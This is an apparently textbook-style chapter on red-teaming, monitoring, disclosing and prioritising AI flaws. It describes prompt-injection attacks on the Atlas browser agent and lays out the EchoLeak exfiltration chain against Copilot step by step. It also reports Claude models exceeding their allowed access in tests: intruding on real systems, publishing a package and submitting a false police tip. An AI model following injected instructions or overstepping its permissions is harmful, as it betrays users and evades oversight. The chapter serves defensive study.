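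OpenAI has described this process for ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. In Atlas's agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, so a successful prompt injection can do harm through the user's own accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that users were sharing working prompt injections within days of the browser's launch in October 2025. Fortune (2025) also reported in December that Brave, a rival browser company, had warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

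OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets out a loop with these steps:

1. OpenAI trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, so that successful attacks earn a reward. The goals are realistic harms that take many steps, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction.
2. The attacking model can try out a draft in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns a full record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacking model revises the draft, often several times.
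3. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent against these attacks, giving priority to the ones that beat the current version.
4. Engineers use the same records to improve the safeguards around the model, including its monitoring and safety instructions.
5. OpenAI releases the new version to all Atlas users and goes on searching. It can also feed in techniques that it sees real attackers using.

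The attacking model led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in an email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI also found a new class of attack this way, which prompted the security update it announced in December 2025.

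OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because its attacking model has access to reasoning that the company does not show to users. An attacking model that keeps adapting is also a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. But the attacking and defending models could keep improving against each other without covering an attack that a person would try. OpenAI published neither the attack success rates from before and after the update nor the time between finding the new attacks and releasing the fix. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much safer the browser became or how quickly OpenAI finds and fixes new attacks.

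OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully "solved". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, read its confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow tasks. In February 2026 it added Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, an optional setting for people at high risk. This mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages so that the model cannot send data to live websites. Such a restriction can stop data from leaking even through an attack that testing never found, but it makes the agent less useful.

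### Human experts

An operator that hires human red-teamers gives them a goal, a time limit and some level of access to the system. They report which attacks worked and how much harm they think each could do. People are better than an automated search at noticing kinds of harm that nobody had listed. However, specialists are expensive, so an operator cannot repeat a full exercise every time it edits the standing instructions.

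Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions lapse. Under their scheme, auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, review the system again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

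A security test that finds no weaknesses is hard to interpret. If a team gives up after two days, it has shown only that the system withstands two days of that team's work, and a better team might have found a weakness in an afternoon. Recording how long a team takes to find a weakness is more informative.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, roughly 40 times as long. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and the strength of those safeguards varied by model and type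 of misuse.

This is a large improvement, but any organised group can manage seven hours of skilled work. The figure also measures only the time taken to first discover a jailbreak. Once somebody shares one that works, other people can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

One developer's progress also doesn't represent the whole industry's. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques to attack four leading models. Two of the models had tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

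### Monitoring real use

Monitoring can reveal attacks that no tester imagined, because the attempts come from real users and attackers. The operator records conversations and agents' actions, and a monitor flags suspicious ones for people to review. The computing costs fairly little per conversation, but human review is expensive.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and ten of them are successful attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will find nine attacks and about 1,000 false positives, so reviewers will read more than 100 harmless conversations for every real attack. Raising the threshold for flagging would save reviewers time but let more attacks through. Many operators scan in stages, first running a filter that takes little compute on every conversation, then a more capable model on the ones it flags.

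Monitoring also takes away some of users' privacy. If a contract or privacy law stops the operator from keeping records, the operator cannot check past use for an attack it learns about later. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines.

Anthropic's 2026 searches of its own records are good evidence of what a large scan can miss. The records came from tests and internal use, and many of the tests ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often Claude misbehaves for customers. But rare events are about as hard to find in a huge archive of customer records.

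In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had left out.

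Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The earlier search had missed the January incident because Anthropic had not included the right records, so a more accurate detector would not have helped.

None of the affected organisations in the July disclosure had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026). In one incident, Claude put a software package online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. A review months later can help with the repair, but only a monitor that acts immediately can prevent harm that happens so quickly. Anthropic built such a monitor after these incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects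 attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The false police tip

Anthropic kept widening its review and moved on to less serious behaviour. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

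In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) says Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, while Anthropic's own report says it did so on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

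The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was marked as spam in the website's records and that nobody forwarded it to the police. But the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, so the case would probably have stayed hidden without the review.

Detection took eight times as long as reporting, possibly because the model had not clearly broken its instructions. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those rules could easily have missed the tip.

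Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The published evidence is not enough to estimate how common they are. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, and that the review was still unfinished.

Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every case the paper describes when the company tested them. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this result has the same weakness as a perfect score on a stored suite. The company did not rely on it, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

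### Reports from outsiders

Outside researchers, customers and hobbyists try things that a company's own staff would not. Some companies offer a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each valid report of a weakness. These companies also need staff to reproduce the reported weaknesses and reject mistaken reports. A bounty misses the weaknesses that people keep to themselves, sell or post on social media instead of reporting to the company.

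Bounties can cover bias as well as security. In 2021 Twitter ran what it called the first bounty for algorithmic bias, which covered its much-criticised photo-cropping tool. It released the code, published the scoring rules in advance and offered a top prize of $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the tool favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Entrants could run the tool on their own computers as often as they liked, which is impossible with most commercial chat models.

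Someone who tests a commercial model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use, and may lose their account or face legal action. A safe harbour is a developer's commitment, or a legal rule, that protects people who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for researchers and auditors, provided that auditors follow established good practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability.

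*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed safe harbours, a standard flaw report and a coordination centre. In the report, the finder would identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. The centre would pass the report to every developer whose model might be affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others. The paper defined flaws broadly enough to include biases, so fairness and security teams could use the same channel.

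Software companies already have a center of this kind, the CERT Coordination Center. Since 1988, it has taken reports of vulnerabilities, worked with affected companies on fixes, and published advisories once the fixes are out. Under this arrangement, known as coordinated disclosure, the finder typically stays silent for a few months, and the company cannot suppress the finding forever. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process. The tool will work only if AI developers respond to the reports.

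### The dispute over disclosing jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that researchers who find a jailbreak often have no safe way to report it. By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed, and it was unclear whether a researcher could warn another company whose model had the same weakness. The developers also graded the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules.

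Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Criminals can use a jailbreak until the developer fixes it, and a report may contain instructions that the safeguards are supposed to withhold. Another reason Google gives for leaving jailbreaks out of its programme is that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google asks people to use the reporting buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, and that the buttons let users complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced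 it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers are protecting themselves. A successful jailbreak is embarrassing, and a written record of a known danger could help someone sue. The evidence that developers are worried about lawsuits is indirect, mainly OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill to limit developers' liability, and a warning from legal scholars. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But that work also gives them useful knowledge of how the reporting channels operate.

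The disagreement over publishing jailbreaks depends partly on whether developers can fix them the way they fix software bugs. Publishing the details of a software bug does little harm once customers have installed the fix. But a developer may block one jailbreak while close variants still work, and the original may still work on open-weight models that nobody can recall. If so, publishing the full method could be dangerous long after the developer has blocked it.

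The August proposal makes some allowance for this by letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers. Anthropic already permits coordinated publication in its separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body eventually take reports all year round and publish how many jailbreaks it receives for each model, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. Customers could then compare how quickly developers respond, which they cannot do from accounts like the one OpenAI gave of Atlas.

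## Deciding which flaws to fix first

An operator that keeps testing will usually know of more flaws than its engineers can fix at once. To rank them, it has to consider severity, which is how much harm a flaw can do, and urgency, which is how soon that harm will come if nobody acts. A weakness that could expose every customer's records is severe, but it may not be urgent if the only person who knows about it is a researcher who has promised to keep quiet. A hiring model that rejects too many older applicants does less harm per day than such a leak would, but it is more urgent because the harm has already begun.

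Security teams used to rank software flaws mostly by severity, but they now give more weight to urgency. Their methods work well for some AI flaws, but jailbreaks and bias need different methods.

### How security teams rank software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw with the damage to confidentiality (reading data), integrity (altering it) and availability (putting a system out of action). Scores from 7 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9 or more are critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". CVSS allows adjustments for real attacks and for how much the affected machine matters to its owner, but NIST's public database gives only base scores. If a company publishes no details of a flaw, NIST assumes the worst and scores it 10.

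The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) deals with urgency. It is a machine-learning model that estimates the chance that attackers will use a published flaw within the next 30 days. SANS Internet Storm Center puts its inputs at about 1,400 signals, which include published attack code and reports of current threats. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two rules for choosing what to fix, using about 239,000 published flaws and the attacks seen in the following 30 days:

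| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that attackers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Fix the highest EPSS scores, for similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

A team would fix about 121,000 flaws under the CVSS rule and about 14,000 under the EPSS rule. Picking half the flaws at random would cover about half of the attacked ones, so the CVSS rule is only slightly better than chance. Empirical Security trains EPSS and sells support for it, which is a reason for some caution, but the eightfold difference in work would still be large if the figures were somewhat off. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the version released in June 2026 scores 0.633, up from 0.514, on a measure of how well it ranks attacked flaws above the rest, where a perfect model would score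 1.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. There is no need to predict whether a flaw on this list will be exploited, because it already has been. However, attackers can use a flaw for some time before CISA adds it.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. The team answers a few questions about a flaw to reach an instruction. The general-purpose tree in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* has five inputs, including whether attackers can automate the attack and how it would affect public well-being. The most urgent of its four outcomes, "Act", calls for the involvement of the organisation's leaders and a fix as soon as possible.

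In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank their fixes with a simpler tree. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reduces it to four yes-or-no questions that lead to four response times:

- Is the flaw on the list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can outsiders reach the affected machine?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control, as opposed to partial?

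An agency that answers yes to all four questions has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether somebody has already broken in. Agencies must follow these timelines from 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws for which no patch exists. That gap would matter a great deal for AI models, whose developers often cannot remove a flaw completely.

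### EchoLeak, an AI flaw that fits CVSS

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a worker's emails and files to answer questions. The attacker only had to send the worker an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past each of Microsoft's defences:

1. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if they were for the human recipient. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed them.
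2. Later, the worker asked Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieved the email along with the relevant files and followed the instructions.
3. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the confidential data. Microsoft removed ordinary outside links from answers, but the attacker used a different link format that the filter did not recognise.
4. The worker's screen tried to load the image automatically. Security rules blocked unknown websites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rules allowed. The service fetched the address and so delivered the data to the attacker.

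The worker never had to click anything, and the email told Copilot not to mention it in the answer.

*PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (Positive Technologies, 2025) lists the ratings behind EchoLeak's CVSS score of 9.3. The attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, and needs no account and no action by the user, which gives 3.89 for ease of attack. It causes a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability, which gives 4.72 for damage. Because the attack crosses from one protected area into another, the formula multiplies the sum of these two numbers by 1.08, which gives (3.89 + 4.72) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3.

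CVSS works here because the attack has an ordinary victim, the company whose files leak. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* makes the same point about AI security flaws in general, using the example of an attacker who tricks a customer-service chatbot into misusing its order-lookup tool.

The score is a poor guide to urgency, and the public tools could not have helped Microsoft judge it either. EPSS covers only published flaws, and nobody had attacked customers this way, so EchoLeak did not belong on CISA's list. Microsoft had to judge for itself how likely someone else was to find the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call Microsoft's patches "emergency" patches, although the full fix reached its servers in May, about four months after Aim Security reported the flaw. Aim Security published the details on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had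 used the flaw, so the delay apparently did no harm, but Microsoft could not have known that in advance.

### What CVSS misses in a jailbreak

Suppose someone jailbreaks a chatbot and gets working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The chatbot's own data are still private and unaltered, and the service is still running. An assessor who considered only the chatbot would find no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the CVSS formula would give a score of 0. The victims would be other organisations, attacked later with the ransomware. The jailbreak might not get an entry in the shared catalogue of vulnerabilities, since NIST notes that an entry requires at least one of those three losses.

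The harm also depends on what the attacker could have done without the model, which CVSS does not take into account. A jailbreak that produces a well-known example of an attack embarrasses the developer, but it gives a criminal nothing new.

Some companies avoid the problem by giving every flaw in a category the same priority. Bugcrowd's *Defining and prioritizing AI vulnerabilities for security testing* puts prompt injection, which it defines to include role-play jailbreaks, in P1, its top class. This method is quick to apply, but it gives EchoLeak the same starting priority as a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, so it does little to help a team sort fifty jailbreaks.

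### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks in July 2026, after a disputed jailbreak had led the US government to restrict its model Claude Fable 5. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it with Anthropic. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has four axes:

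| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as much with existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack takes one prompt, or succeeds within a try or two |
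| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | The technique is public, or almost anyone could find it |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might help expert hackers greatly but still take days of prompting to reproduce. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because picking the one good answer out of ten takes much of the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

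The assessor then works out a level:

1. Score the capability gain, from 0 to 4. If it is 0, stop there and record the jailbreak as CJS-0, "informational".
2. Otherwise score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a provisional level. CJS-1 is low, CJS-2 medium, CJS-3 high and CJS-4 critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.
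4. Raise the level if the total understates the danger. Nobody may lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's level. A single output may be dangerous enough to justify it, such as a new and critical vulnerability in widely used software. The developer may be unable to block the jailbreak soon, or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with other unfixed flaws. This discretion matters because a technique that finds only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, even if half the world's servers have it.

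Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a harmless database attack of a kind taught in common tutorials is CJS-0.

The scale is a clear improvement on the unpublished rules developers have often used to grade jailbreak reports. Its main weakness for deciding what to fix first is that it adds severity and urgency together. Capability gain and breadth describe how much harm a jailbreak could do, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the harm could come. A secret jailbreak that helps experts could therefore get the same total as a public one that helps only beginners, even though the developer should block the public one today and may have a few weeks to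 repair the secret one carefully. Teams that use the scale should keep the four scores alongside the level and rescore a secret jailbreak as soon as it leaks.

None of the four axes records whether attackers are using the jailbreak, although developers can often check this in their logs. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the axes also omit what the jailbroken model can access. The same technique is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. Anthropic cannot score this for its customers, so each operator would have to adjust the level for its own product. Resilient Cyber expects most will not, because most organisations never made the equivalent adjustment to CVSS scores.

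### The moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, which a huge number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to find the same flaw today rates CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and the capability gain is zero.

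This makes sense for a single flaw that everybody knows about. It also reflects how the field changes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that a capability that is advanced today may become common defensive practice later. Blocking a model from work that free tools already do would inconvenience defenders and barely slow attackers.

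One objection to the baseline is that each developer could cite other developers' unfixed models as a reason not to fix its own. If jailbreaks of three companies' models all produced the same kind of attack code, and no other tool could, each company would compare its model with the other two, find no capability gain and record CJS-0. None of them would have to fix its model, even though attackers would lose the capability if all three did.

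The objection is partly right, but how much of it holds depends on which tools count as already available. An ordinary scanner or an open-weight model belongs in the baseline because nobody can withdraw it. A rival's commercial model is different because the rival could fix it. If that model helps attackers only after it is jailbroken, counting it in the baseline treats one unfixed flaw as a reason to leave another unfixed. A developer could even cite its own other models in this way. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 report showed that several weaker models could reproduce the worrying output, and two of the four named were Anthropic's own.

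But the baseline correctly reflects how little a fix achieves when only one company makes it, since attackers can switch to another company's model. An assessor could therefore score a jailbreak that works on several companies' models twice, first against everything available now and then against only the tools that nobody can withdraw. If the first score is zero and the second is high, the developers should fix their models together.

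*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that two US government bodies reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from many developers. They would then rate it on four axes: how many subjects it works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the output is, and how many people can obtain it. CNAS also gives a low rating to capabilities that are already available, so this baseline is not just a convenience for developers. Under its proposal, the government would make the comparison instead of developers, using its own tests of the other models.

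A rival score treats the spread of a jailbreak in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, BM is the share of tested models it affects, RT is the share of tested subjects it works on, and FD reflects how dangerous the output is. In a test of five vendors, a jailbreak that works on all of them gets 2 points more from BV than one that works on a single vendor's models. Under Anthropic's baseline, working on all five vendors' models could lower the score, possibly to zero. 0DIN's score is better for spotting industry-wide flaws, but it cannot show whether attackers gain anything they could not get from a search engine.

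### A score for agents

The software-security organisation OWASP is working on a broader system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 starts from a flaw's CVSS score, then considers ten factors that can amplify the flaw's effects when the system is an agent that acts through tools. The final score also accounts for the current threat and any safeguards.

AIVSS covers some of what the CJS scale leaves out, such as what the model can do in a particular product. But because it starts from CVSS, it fits flaws like EchoLeak better than it fits a jailbreak whose only result is dangerous text. OWASP also cautions that ordinal scales show that one flaw is worse than another, but not by how much. Adding or multiplying such ratings gives a number that looks more exact than it is, and the same caution applies to the CJS total.

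Resilient Cyber argues for moving Anthropic's work to OWASP or a similar body, because people will doubt a scale that belongs to the companies it rates. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so he or she has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented among the founding members, so the move would reduce the companies' influence but not end it.

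### Ranking bias

Bias has no equivalent of CVSS, but a team can rank biases by how many people each one affects, how serious the decision is, whether the operator can reverse the harm, and what the law requires.

The number of people affected is often the easiest part of a flaw's urgency to estimate. Suppose a company's hiring filter screens 2,000 applicants a day from one group and wrongly rejects 12% of them, against 7% of everyone else. The 5-point difference amounts to 100 extra wrongful rejections a day. The count is much rougher for a chat model, because a stereotype in a story affects many readers slightly, and nobody knows how many.

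Ranking biases by the number of people they harm tends to put small groups last. Suppose one bias causes a model to wrongly reject 30% of a group of 1,000 people, and another causes it to wrongly reject 0.5% of a group of 100,000. The second bias would rank first because it affects 500 people rather than 300, even though each person in the smaller group is sixty times as likely to be wrongly rejected. A team should consider the rate within each group as well as the total.

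The seriousness and reversibility of a harm can matter more than the number of people affected. Galinkin argues that a discriminatory sentencing tool should be suspended at once, while a photo-cropping tool could stay in service during repair. This is easy to defend on both grounds, because a year in prison is a serious harm that nobody can undo, while a user can crop a photo again. Some harms are reversible only for a limited time. If the hiring company has kept the rejected applications, it can reconsider them until the jobs are filled, so a bias that seems moderately urgent may be very urgent if the vacancy closes within days. The company should save those applications before it starts the repair.

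Legal exposure should be recorded separately from the other factors used to rank flaws. A legal deadline can move a flaw to the front of the queue because the company has to meet it. But the law covers some groups and decisions more fully than others. A company that ranked bias mainly by the chance of a lawsuit would neglect people who are badly treated in ways the law does not cover, or who cannot afford to sue.

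A vulnerability may do no harm until someone attacks, but a biased model usually treats people unfairly from the first day of use. Bias therefore resembles a flaw already on the list of exploited vulnerabilities, though there is more often doubt about whether it is real. When the evidence is weak and the affected decision is minor, it may be best to collect another month of data.

### One queue for both kinds of flaw

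None of these scales ranks bias and security flaws together, though some come close. CISA's general-purpose tree includes public well-being, and the website Starlog describes a version of AIVSS that weights a flaw by its effect on society, from 0.5 for low to 1.5 for high. A flaw in a face-recognition system would therefore count for more when the police use the system than when a family sorts photos with it. But the weight adjusts the score of a security weakness, so a model that is biased without anyone attacking it still gets no score.

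*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) proposed a shared process for disclosing AI flaws that go beyond security, but the operator would still need to decide which to handle first.

One way to compare flaws is by the harm expected from each extra day of delay. In an invented example, the hiring company's filter wrongly rejects 100 people a day. The company also has an unpublished vulnerability, with a 1% chance each day that an attacker will find it and expose 50,000 customer accounts. The expected harm is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 accounts a day. If somebody publishes the details, the daily chance rises to 20% and the expected harm on the first day rises to 10,000 accounts.

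The company must now decide how bad a wrongful rejection is compared with an exposed account. If it counts one rejection as equal to 20 exposed accounts, the order depends on publication:

| Flaw | Expected harm per day | In units of one exposed account |
|---|---|---|
| Biased filter | 100 wrongful rejections | 2,000 |
| Vulnerability, unpublished | 500 exposed accounts | 500 |
| Vulnerability, published | 10,000 exposed accounts | 10,000 |

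Fixing the vulnerability becomes more urgent than fixing the filter once the vulnerability is public. Its severity doesn't change, since an attack would expose 50,000 accounts either way. If the finder has announced a publication date, the company can plan to fix the vulnerability before then.

The figure of 20 is a moral judgement, and people will disagree about it. They may not need to agree exactly, because any figure between 5 and 100 gives the same order as the table. The company should choose the figure before it considers any particular repair, because it may otherwise be tempted to favour its customers over applicants, who pay it nothing.

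The 1% is also a guess, and EPSS cannot provide a better estimate for an unpublished flaw. But the vulnerability would take priority over the filter only if its daily chance were above 2,000 / 50,000 = 4%. The security team may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 4% than to estimate it precisely.

The time each repair takes can change the order again. Suppose the same engineers need ten days to fix the filter and one day to fix the unpublished vulnerability. If they start with the filter, it does 20,000 units of harm before they finish. The vulnerability stays open for eleven days, with about a 10.5% chance of attack over that time and an expected harm of about 5,200 units. The total is about 25,200. If they start with the vulnerability, the total is 500 + 11 × 2,000 = 22,500. Doing the quick job first is better here, even though the filter does four times as much harm per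 day.

An attacker can expose the same 50,000 accounts only once, so the company cannot add another 10,000 to the expected total for every day after publication. The chance of an attack within three days is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which makes the expected total about 24,400 accounts. An average also does not distinguish 100 certain rejections every day from a small chance of a disaster. A company that could not survive the exposure of 50,000 accounts might reasonably fix the vulnerability first, whatever the averages are.

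A team should also list temporary measures as separate jobs, because they are often quick. The hiring company could have recruiters start reviewing every application the filter rejects that afternoon, which might reduce the daily harm enough for the engineers to finish other work first. Security rules sometimes allow this. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, lets providers reduce a vulnerability until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. The vulnerability may then not need a full repair.

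## Fixes that leave the model's weights unchanged

An operator can often contain a flaw within hours by changing the system around the model, such as its instructions, filters or tools. This gives the developer time to fix the model itself. Until then, the tendency to misbehave stays in the model's weights, so the flaw can return if someone bypasses the change or a later update undoes it. The quickest fixes usually affect the most users. Switching off a feature can take minutes but deprives everybody of it, while a good filter takes longer to build but blocks only a small share of requests.

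### Switching off a feature or the whole model

Switching off a feature works against any kind of flaw, because engineers do not need to know the cause. Google did this in February 2024, three weeks after its chatbot Gemini gained the ability to create images of people, because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, traced the problem partly to Google's attempt to avoid bias. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return a single ethnic group, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

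Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate images of people and left the rest of Gemini running. It took six months to bring the feature back. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on 28 August that Google had improved its testing and added limits, including a ban on photorealistic images of identifiable people. Paying English-speaking users were to get the feature first, according to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*.

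A shutdown does more damage when other companies have built products on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it could break those products and, in some industries, cause deaths. They advise developers to arrange substitutes beforehand, such as a less capable model or human staff, and to agree with customers that access may stop. They also suggest automatic triggers for failures that spread too fast for people to respond.

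### Returning to an earlier version

In a rollback, the operator returns users to an earlier version of the model that it has kept. This only helps with flaws that an update introduced, and it also removes the update's improvements. If the update closed a security hole, the rollback reopens it. A company that rents its model can roll back only if the supplier still offers the old version.

In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back an update that made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT's users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The case is useful because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timings, though flattery is not a bias or a vulnerability in the usual sense. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions to reduce the harm.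 It began the rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours over it, to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users did.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, as would be expected if it flattered them. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements looked good. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse.

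At OpenAI's scale, deploying the new instructions took less time than restoring the old model. However, an operator has to write and test new instructions, whereas it already knows how the old model behaves.

### Changing the standing instructions

An edit to the standing instructions can take effect as soon as the operator deploys it. It can correct a model's tone, stop it volunteering opinions, or tell it to ignore an applicant's name. It is a weak defence against jailbreaks, because attackers write their prompts to override instructions. An edit can also change the model's behaviour in conversations the operator never considered.

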